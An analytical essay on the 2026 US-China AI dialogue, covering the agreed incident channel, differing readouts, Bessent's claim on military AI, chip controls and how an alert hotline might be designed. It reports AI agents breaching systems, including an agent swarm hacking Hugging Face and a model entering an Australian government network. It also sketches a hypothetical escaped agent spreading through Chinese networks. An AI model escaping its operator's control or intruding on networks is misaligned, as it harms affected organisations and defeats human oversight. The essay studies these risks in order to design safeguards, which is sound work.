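Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, but Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had both discussed the idea in television interviews.

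Bessent talked mostly about how fast the new models were improving. He told CNBC that Anthropic's Mythos, an American model unusually good at hacking, had been a "step function jump", and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. He said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Both governments run large hacking operations, but neither would want criminals or terrorists to have the same abilities.

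Bessent did not mention hacking in that part of the interview, so the connection is an inference, but the administration's next move supports it. By July, the administration had pressed Anthropic to disable worldwide access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

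Asia Times (2026) reported another explanation from Chinese commentators, who said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. The partnerships cannot explain an agreement the presidents had made two months earlier. A more general fear of Chinese competition might have contributed, although Bessent and Trump both insisted in May that the United States was well ahead.

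Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but added that "we want to have some guardrails". Academic reactions were mixed. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising", while DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, introduced the new channels as an "uncertain promise".

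### The New York talks and the state visit

In July Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, predicted that the first meeting would settle little and might at best define basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The meeting took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side, with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI discussion in one sentence at the end.

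Bessent gave more detail, saying that the two sides had agreed on a formal channel that would include an emergency hotline, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. The aim was a shared understanding of major risks, such as AI agents that escape human control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The US proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

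Economic officials had replaced the diplomats and security specialists who met in Geneva. China's commerce ministry called the New York discussion the first AI dialogue, so it evidently did not count Geneva. The change has advantages, because Bessent and He meet often, have concessions to trade and can speak for their presidents. But neither specialises in AI or military operations, and a collapse in the trade talks could now end the AI talks too.

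Xi began his state visit three days later. At the White House on 24 September, he told Trump that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also called for joint efforts to prevent AI misuse and for humans to stay in control of AI. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking, according to the Chinese service of the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026).

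On the same day, a *New York Times* reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to confirm the hotline Bessent had described (Beijing Daily, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*, 2026). Two days later, Beijing confirmed "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" in its list of results from the visit. Neither government used the word "hotline" in its written summary.

### The September readouts compared

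*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both readouts. They are so similar that officials must have negotiated most of the wording.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
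| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Mentions no such agreement |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", and the White House evidently used "SI incidents" to mean incidents involving any AI. Researchers usually reserve the word *superintelligence* for systems far more capable than people at almost everything, and few present-day accidents would count as "SI incidents" in that sense.

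Beijing has not adopted the term "super intelligence." In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the presidents' November meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Trump wants cooperation on "super intelligence" (超级智能), while Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" (人工智能). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House saying that the presidents had agreed on a common name. If they did, only the US government has acted on it.

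The difference over dates is smaller, but it gave Washington more flexibility, because an exchange in October would have met the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments also promised an "exchange", which could mean anything from a two-day meeting of specialists to a conversation between ministers.

Neither government said what counted as an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test system and copied itself onto rented servers in Ohio without doing damage. Chinese officials worried about loss of control might consider that serious, while American officials looking for threats to national security might not, or might treat it as a Chinese intrusion.

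The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs in the summit's results (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more positive. He thought the emphasis on working-level contacts was an attempt to make stable relations depend less on the two presidents.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

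On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry had led the Geneva delegation, but Mao Ning, a spokeswoman, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site.

Some of the planned agenda came out through Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an account linked to Chinese state media. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been very short in September, so the two sides had left specific issues for November. The commentary listed three possible topics:

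- how to classify risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one;
- how to bring more countries into the discussion.

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the channel for alerts. The two agendas overlapped on incidents and human control, but Bessent did not propose involving other countries, and the Chinese commentary did not mention testing before release.

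Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for better coordination to prevent AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. He Lifeng attended, and Bessent was in Shenzhen for the summit, so the two could easily have discussed AI separately, but neither government is known to have announced a working session of the dialogue. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, on what the dialogue should cover next. A caption in the commentary still described the next exchange as "set for November".

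It is therefore unclear whether the dialogue met as promised. Officials may have held a session without publicity, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. The second would satisfy the September wording but leave most of the work undone. Even if the presidents endorsed an alert channel, officials would still have to decide who will answer it and what they will be told.

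There is also no public sign that the channel is working. On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments were "establishing" it, according to Sputnik's translation of his speech. By early December, neither government had announced which offices would run it or reported that anyone had sent a test message.

The Washington-Moscow hotline, the US-China presidential hotline and the Defense Telephone Link were all working within about two months of being agreed. By early December 2026, more than two months had passed since the AI agreement. The comparison is a little unfair, because officials had settled many details of the older links before signing, whereas in September 2026 the two governments agreed only that there should be a channel.

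### Bessent's claim about military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached a new agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

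If this account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how far because Bessent described it in different ways. He spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later of launching a "major military operation". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without human approval would break the first version but probably not the other two. Under the last version, a general could approve an invasion and let AI systems choose every target.

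Xinhua's account does not confirm the agreement. It quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control, but neither his remarks nor Trump's mention military decisions. No Chinese statement confirming Bessent's version is publicly known. Xi's general principle is compatible with that version, though, and the two presidents may well have discussed military decisions in private. Chinese readouts often leave out points that an American official emphasises.

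But American officials have overstated a Chinese promise before, as James Baker did over the M-11 missile in 1991. Bessent, too, was describing the results of a trip that his president wanted to present as a success. At one point he seemed to refer to a document, saying "it says that both sides agree", but neither government has published one.

There is even less public detail about the "minimum guardrails". Reuters mentioned human involvement "and other safeguards", but did not identify the others. Neither government has published a list, and the only guardrail anyone has described is the one in Bessent's interview.

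### Chip controls and global rules

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could still buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to develop chips of their own.

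The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked about it on 16 November, Mao Ning objected to drawing ideological lines in AI or forming "closed and exclusive" circles, according to China News Service (2026). After the September summit, the state outlet China Economic Net (2026) had similarly argued in a commentary on the new dialogue that technology barriers would raise costs and leave less room for cooperation, although it praised the dialogue as a way to reduce misjudgments.

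Bessent sees no contradiction between the talks and the controls. He argued that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that human involvement in military operations had nothing to do with competition. His view has some historical support, since Washington restricted high-technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years it negotiated arms agreements with Moscow.

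The parallel is weaker for AI because the export controls and the talks concern the same technology. The Soviet Union did not need American parts to build its missiles, whereas Chinese AI companies have wanted American chips. Chinese officials may therefore suspect that discussing dangerous models will give Washington new reasons for restrictions. If Beijing alerted Washington that a Chinese company's model had escaped control, American officials might use the alert to argue for tighter chip limits, which would be a good reason for Beijing not to send it.

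The two governments also disagree about who should make rules for AI. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan reported that Washington had asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

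China wants the United Nations to take the main role and has recently founded an international organisation for AI cooperation. On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun that the new bilateral arrangement reflected American thinking more than Chinese, and asked whether Beijing was changing its position (Sputnik has the full question). Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel. He said Beijing was also willing to talk to Washington, and that doing so was part of building stable relations, according to Xinhua's Japanese service.

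This disagreement need not prevent an alert channel, since two governments can warn each other of an accident without agreeing on the role of the United Nations. It is more likely to limit the rest of the dialogue. For example, if officials agreed on a way to grade AI risks, Beijing would probably want to propose it to other countries, and Washington might see that as the drift Kratsios warned against.

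### The four tests applied to AI

The results on contact are mixed so far. Senior officials can evidently reach each other, as Bessent and He did in September, but that was at a scheduled meeting during trade talks. Nobody is known to have used the AI incident channel, so there is no evidence of how long an urgent message would take to reach someone with authority to act on it.

The talks may have given each side some information. Trump said after the May summit that Xi had been "very surprised at how well we have done" with AI. If so, Xi learned something about American progress, but Trump is the only source and was boasting about the American lead at the time. The planned exchange on testing models would be more useful because it could show each government what the other considers dangerous, even if neither disclosed how its best models worked.

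There is no good evidence that the talks have restrained either country. Neither is known to have delayed a model or given up a military system because of them. Washington pressured Anthropic because of a hacking incident, not because of the talks. Bessent's version of the promise on military AI might restrain both militaries more than the 2024 nuclear statement did, because armed forces have practical reasons to give machines more autonomy in fast-moving combat. For the same reason, each side would want to know exactly what the other had promised before holding back.

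The Geneva talks did not survive a change of president. Their successor has proved a little more durable. Beijing went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the new chip controls, the nine-country agreement and American spying allegations connected with Nvidia, which China called a smear. But it was hosting a large regional summit that week and had its own reasons to keep the atmosphere friendly. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge, which offers little assurance about a channel meant to outlast them.

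A dispute over Taiwan would be a harder test. At the same meeting, Xi told Trump that the United States had to keep doing "the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid a serious setback in relations. Trade could cause trouble sooner, because the tariff truce expires in January. If it lapses and an AI system then causes a serious accident, the officials who set up the channel for reporting it will also be fighting over tariffs.

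## Designing AI talks in the light of the record

Officials still have to settle who will staff the AI incident channel, what would justify an alert and what should happen after one. The earlier hotlines and agreements suggest some answers, but a runaway AI system poses problems that a collision at sea does not.

### What is new about AI incidents

The people who know most about an AI incident will probably work for a company, whereas after a collision at sea each navy can question its own crew. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of about 700 AI agents from OpenAI, an American developer, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. A model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain the intrusion, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite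 Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities understand the technology but only governments can manage a national crisis. Authority is also scattered within Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American agencies and offices that could contribute, and finds that none is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or talking with a rival. How quickly the two governments can use a channel also depends on how soon the company involved alerts its own government.

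Sending an alert can also reveal sensitive information. A government that reports a runaway AI system may have to disclose which networks the system entered and which software flaw it exploited, possibly before anyone has fixed the flaw. A captain who reports a collision gives away little, because the other crew saw it too.

Blame is also harder to establish with AI. Warships fly flags, and radar operators can trace a missile back to its launch site. An AI agent could run on a model from one country, on rented servers in a second, for a user in a third. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution points out that a system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might struggle to tell an accident from an ordered attack.

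Limits on AI software would be hard to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show what a model is able to do. Singer (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that models also change after release, because developers update them and users discover new abilities. Large data centres are easier to find, so inspectors could check a limit on computing power more easily than a limit on a model's skills. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so such a limit would gradually restrain them less.

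### What to report, and who may report it

The rules for military encounters set no figure for the "safe distance" captains should keep, so the two sides can argue about every close pass. An AI agreement to report "serious incidents" would have the same weakness. The missile talks offer a better example, because in 1994 negotiators ended the argument over the M-11's advertised range by covering any missile "inherently" capable of carrying a set weight a set distance.

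The most developed definition of an AI incident is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Their definition covers events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes gradual problems and attacks that clearly come from a state.

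This definition could miss important incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for health statistics during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Nobody seems to have been in danger, so the event would probably fall outside the definition. But if the same model had entered a Chinese ministry's system, officials there would have wanted to know whether the US government had sent it.

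A numerical threshold would leave less to argue about. *Incident reporting*, a proposal for the two countries, lists disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour as one of its triggers. But under that trigger, officials would have to wait for an hour of damage before sending an alert. Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a trigger is useful only if the people who must act on it can get the necessary data in time.

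For urgent alerts, a better test might be whether an AI system is acting outside its operator's control and has reached, or could soon reach, a network in the other country. An official could apply this test without knowing who was to blame or how bad the damage would be. The 2015 cyber pledge depended on proving what a government intended, which nobody could do quickly.

The next choice is who may send an alert, so that nobody waits 12 hours for an answer, as the American ambassador did in April 2001. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says a decision by the Chinese leadership "may take days if not longer". Elmgren and Koh want alerts to reach technical officials without first going up the political chain. Those officials would need protection from accusations of disloyalty.

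Leaders could give them that protection by approving a standard message once, in peacetime. A duty officer would fill in the facts and send it without apologising, assigning blame or promising anything. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Under investigation" may be the most useful on the first day, because an officer can send it before anyone knows what happened. American duty officers would need the same written permission, because General Milley's calls to Beijing got him into trouble at home.

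China has exchanged formal missile-launch notices with Russia since 2009, so it can send some sensitive messages routinely. But commanders plan launches well ahead, so leaders have time to approve each notice. An accident would leave less time for approval, which would make it a much harder test of whether Beijing trusts its duty officers to send messages on their own.

### Receipts, staff and Taiwan

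A text line with an automatic receipt would be an obvious improvement after the silences of 1999 and 2001. For AI alerts, the two sides would also need a way to prove that a message is genuine, since an AI system that could break into government networks might be able to forge one. Officials could exchange authentication codes in person and send test messages every week.

Staffing can affect whether AI talks stay on topic. At the 2024 Geneva meeting, the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the two delegations were mismatched, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Each end of an alert line needs someone who can understand a technical message and someone who can reach a minister at any hour. For the American side, Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and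 Innovation, the government's main contact with American developers. For the Chinese side, they suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's lead AI regulator. A natural candidate from the ministry is Sun Xiaobo, its coordinator for AI, who also met American officials for the 2023 nuclear talks.

Elmgren and Koh would have civilians rather than soldiers run the AI hotline, because Beijing so often suspends military contacts. Jiang wants a military hotline, since automated cyber exchanges could escalate faster than people can intervene. Both arguments have merit, but civilian status offers only partial protection, as Beijing showed in August 2022 when it suspended joint work on climate change, drugs and crime as well as military contacts. The American centre that exchanges nuclear notices with Moscow has a State Department director and a senior military officer as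 deputy. A similar arrangement would give the AI hotline a civilian head and a quick way to reach military commanders.

For the longer term, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes a standing body modelled on the maritime safety meetings, with reviews after each incident. The reviews are worth copying, but the maritime meetings lapsed for more than two years after quarrels over Taiwan and other matters. Alerts should therefore work even when the dialogue is not meeting.

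Donald Rumsfeld's decision to keep the maritime safety talks going after the 2001 collision is a better model for handling a quarrel. The two governments could agree now that suspending the AI dialogue would not suspend the alert line, and that closing the line would require three months' notice. Beijing might still stop answering without announcing it, as in August 2022, but Washington would find out within days, when a weekly test message went unanswered.

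### A hypothetical two-hour intrusion

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test system and starts breaking into other networks through an unknown software flaw. At noon in Washington it has reached ten networks in China, and the number doubles every 15 minutes. By 2 p.m. it has reached 2,560 and stops because it has run out of vulnerable targets. The company notices the escape at 12:10 and tells the government at 12:20.

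| Washington time | Chinese networks affected if nobody acts | With a leader-approved telephone call | With a text alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:30 p.m. | 40 | Washington asks for a call | Washington sends the facts; an automatic receipt comes back |
| 12:45 p.m. | 80 | Chinese officials seek approval | A Chinese duty officer acknowledges the message |
| 1:15 p.m. | 320 | No answer | Chinese technicians block the agent |
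| 2 p.m. | 2,560 | The intrusion has run its course | The total is still 320 |
| 12:30 a.m. | 2,560 | The two officials talk | Leaders can discuss a known accident |

The text alert prevents seven-eighths of the intrusions. It also changes what Chinese leaders believe while the intrusions are under way, because they have an American explanation within the hour. With the telephone call, they spend up to 12 hours watching an attack arrive from American servers without an explanation, and some of them may want to retaliate if it has reached a power company or a military supplier.

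Chinese officials might not believe an American alert about an attack by an AI agent. American leaders received China's warnings before it entered the Korean War but dismissed them. An AI alert, however, can include facts that the Chinese can check, such as the flaw and the addresses the agent is using. If Chinese technicians block those addresses and the attack stops, the rest of the message becomes more believable.

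The outcome in this example depends heavily on how quickly the company tells the government. If its lawyers spend an extra hour deciding whether to do so, Chinese technicians start blocking at 2:15, after the agent has finished. The alert would then save no networks, although China would still get an explanation of the attack about 12 hours sooner than it would from the call.

The text line also depends on somebody being awake. Noon in Washington is midnight or 1 a.m. in Beijing, depending on the season. If the agent had escaped from a Chinese company, a duty officer in Beijing would have to send the first message. If that officer needed 12 hours to get permission, it would be no faster than the telephone.

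### Proposals for the wider dialogue

The two governments have agreed to discuss more than the alert line, and experts disagree about what the rest of the talks should achieve.

MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese specialists to meet regularly and compare how they test models for hacking, for help with weapons and for errors that could damage infrastructure. Neither side would have to give anything up, and each government would decide whether to act on what it learned. Chinese developers have something to learn from such an exchange, since only five of ten leading ones published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, cited in Jewish World Review.

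The export talks support part of this idea, since China built controls fastest where its own officials saw a need for them. But Beijing gave up valuable sales mostly when Washington offered something in return or threatened sanctions. An exchange without bargaining could improve testing in both countries but probably wouldn't persuade either to hold back a model it badly wanted to release.

Lonergan also expects no limits, but sees the talks as a way to build confidence between rivals who both fear AI's effect on decisions about nuclear weapons. The best precedent is advance notice of missile launches, which China has given even without a formal agreement with Washington. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, would extend this to major AI training runs and new military AI systems. That seems less promising, because radar can detect a missile launch anyway, so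 advance notice reveals little, while announcing a training run might tell a rival something it did not know.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge the two governments to develop a habit of talking before a crisis. Milley's October 2020 call supports this advice, because it followed weeks of unofficial messages and an earlier reassurance from the Pentagon. The maritime talks are less encouraging, since Beijing cancelled them in 2022 after two decades of regular meetings. A habit of talking may make conversations more productive without making them more likely to happen during a dispute.

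Some former officials value the talks as a way to learn about Chinese AI. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, said in July that talking gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also spoke of understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to send diplomats who have nothing to disclose. American officials learned nothing new from the 2023 meeting on nuclear weapons, which also suggests modest expectations for AI talks.

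### Sceptics and advocates of limits

American sceptics think China will give up very little and use long negotiations to delay anything stronger. They also warn that Chinese officials may mean something different by the same words. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", for example, he may mean protecting China's technology from foreign threats. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former diplomat Kimmel, sets out these objections and concedes much of them.

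The stronger objection is the warning that the two governments can use the same words to mean different things. McGlynn and Ding (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents and found substantial overlap in some areas, but governments can write similar sentences for different reasons. Negotiators can reduce this risk by agreeing on examples of what their terms cover. Jiang's proposed shared definition of "meaningful human control" is useful for the same reason. Without one, both armies could promise human control while one has an officer approve each target and the other only has an officer switch the system on.

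The charge that Beijing uses talks to delay American measures has less support so far. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, so the talks evidently did not stop it. An alert line would do little to help Beijing delay such measures unless Washington decided to hold them back for the sake of the line.

Other Americans think talks are not enough unless they also set limits on AI development. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) urged President Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* proposes that the two governments discuss how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Kimmel describes a plan that goes further and includes declarations of computing power and a pause in training by 2029. The best argument for limits is that the two countries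 can use an alert line to explain an accident, but the line cannot stop either of them from building a system too dangerous to contain.

The history of nuclear talks is discouraging for AI talks. China has refused nuclear limits while it is catching up, and it is also behind in AI. Washington doesn't want limits either. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

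Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in US-China dialogues to rate twelve possible topics. They gave only two a better-than-even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Six participants in unofficial AI talks were more hopeful about almost every topic. Kimmel drew both groups mostly from personal contacts, so the numbers are only a rough guide. But the officials had seen many promising talks fail, so their low ratings deserve some weight.

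Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also suggests that the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other AI topics. Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems, and Jiang would ban autonomous attacks on them altogether. Neither side could easily check such a promise, because investigators might detect an intrusion without learning whether a person had approved it. The promise could still be worth making, because each government would be safer if its own commanders followed it.

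Chinese proposals for the dialogue are fairly modest. Xiao would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis mechanism later. Xiao also suggests listing critical infrastructure and AI-enabled cyber activities that both sides would treat as unacceptable. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, told Lim and Kok that an alert system would require only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. These ideas are similar enough to the American ones that officials could begin with them.

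Xiao's political advice is harder for Washington to accept. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. This is a reasonable courtesy, but if it became a condition, Beijing could postpone American measures by scheduling more meetings. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing its own agenda, which left Americans to propose most of the topics.

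### What to ask for, and what not to pay

Washington could ask for a Chinese duty office with standing permission to send and acknowledge alerts at any hour. That would address the delay that most limited earlier hotlines. Washington could also ask Beijing to join a technical review after every serious incident.

Beijing could reasonably ask Washington not to use a Chinese alert as grounds for sanctions or export controls. *Incident reporting* likewise predicts that a system will work best if it is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. American officials would probably want an exception for a company that caused an accident through recklessness or theft, and the two sides should argue about that before an incident happens. Beijing could also ask for prompt warning when American models find flaws in software that both countries use. Sharing the fixes would help Chinese hospitals and banks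 without giving anyone in China access to the models.

Neither government should make concessions just to get the other to attend. Washington should not ease chip controls in exchange for a meeting or a general promise to make AI safer. Singer rejects any trade of "chips for safety". One practical reason is that Washington could not take the chips back if Beijing later broke its promise. Chinese experts may keep raising chip controls, since Fudan University calls chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. The trade talks are a better place to discuss those controls.

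Beijing should not have to restrict its open-source models to get a meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander think Beijing would see that demand as an attempt to hold back its industry. Neither side should offer statements about Taiwan in return for talks, because the next arms sale or visit would then put the alert line at risk.

Offering a concession for a specific action is different, as the export talks showed. In AI, Washington might one day offer one for an action it could check, such as inspections at large data centres. The alert line requires little and is useful to both countries, so neither should need to offer a concession to get it.

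### Signs of a working channel by December 2027

By spring 2027, both governments should have named the offices at each end of the channel and published the same definition of an incident in English and Chinese. These routine steps would be the earliest sign of progress. If the two versions still differ by then, or one government still says only that it is "establishing" the channel, officials have probably failed to agree on something important.

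Regular tests would be stronger evidence. The two governments could keep the messages secret but publish how many they sent and how long the replies took. A duty officer who acknowledges a surprise test within 15 minutes on a Chinese national holiday probably has permission to answer. Observers would learn much less from a rehearsed call between Bessent and He, since they already talk.

The most convincing sign that the channel works would be an alert that embarrassed the sender, such as Beijing telling Washington about an escaped Chinese model before American investigators found it, or Washington doing the same for Beijing with an American model. Outsiders might learn of such an alert only months later. A year without alerts would not prove failure if there had been no serious incident. But the channel would have failed if an AI system caused harm in both countries and neither government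 could say that it had used the channel.

The line also has to keep working when the two governments fall out. The tariff truce expires in January 2027, and Washington may announce another arms sale to Taiwan during the year. If Beijing cancels the dialogue in protest but its duty officers still answer the weekly test, the AI channel will have done better than the military telephone lines did in August 2022.
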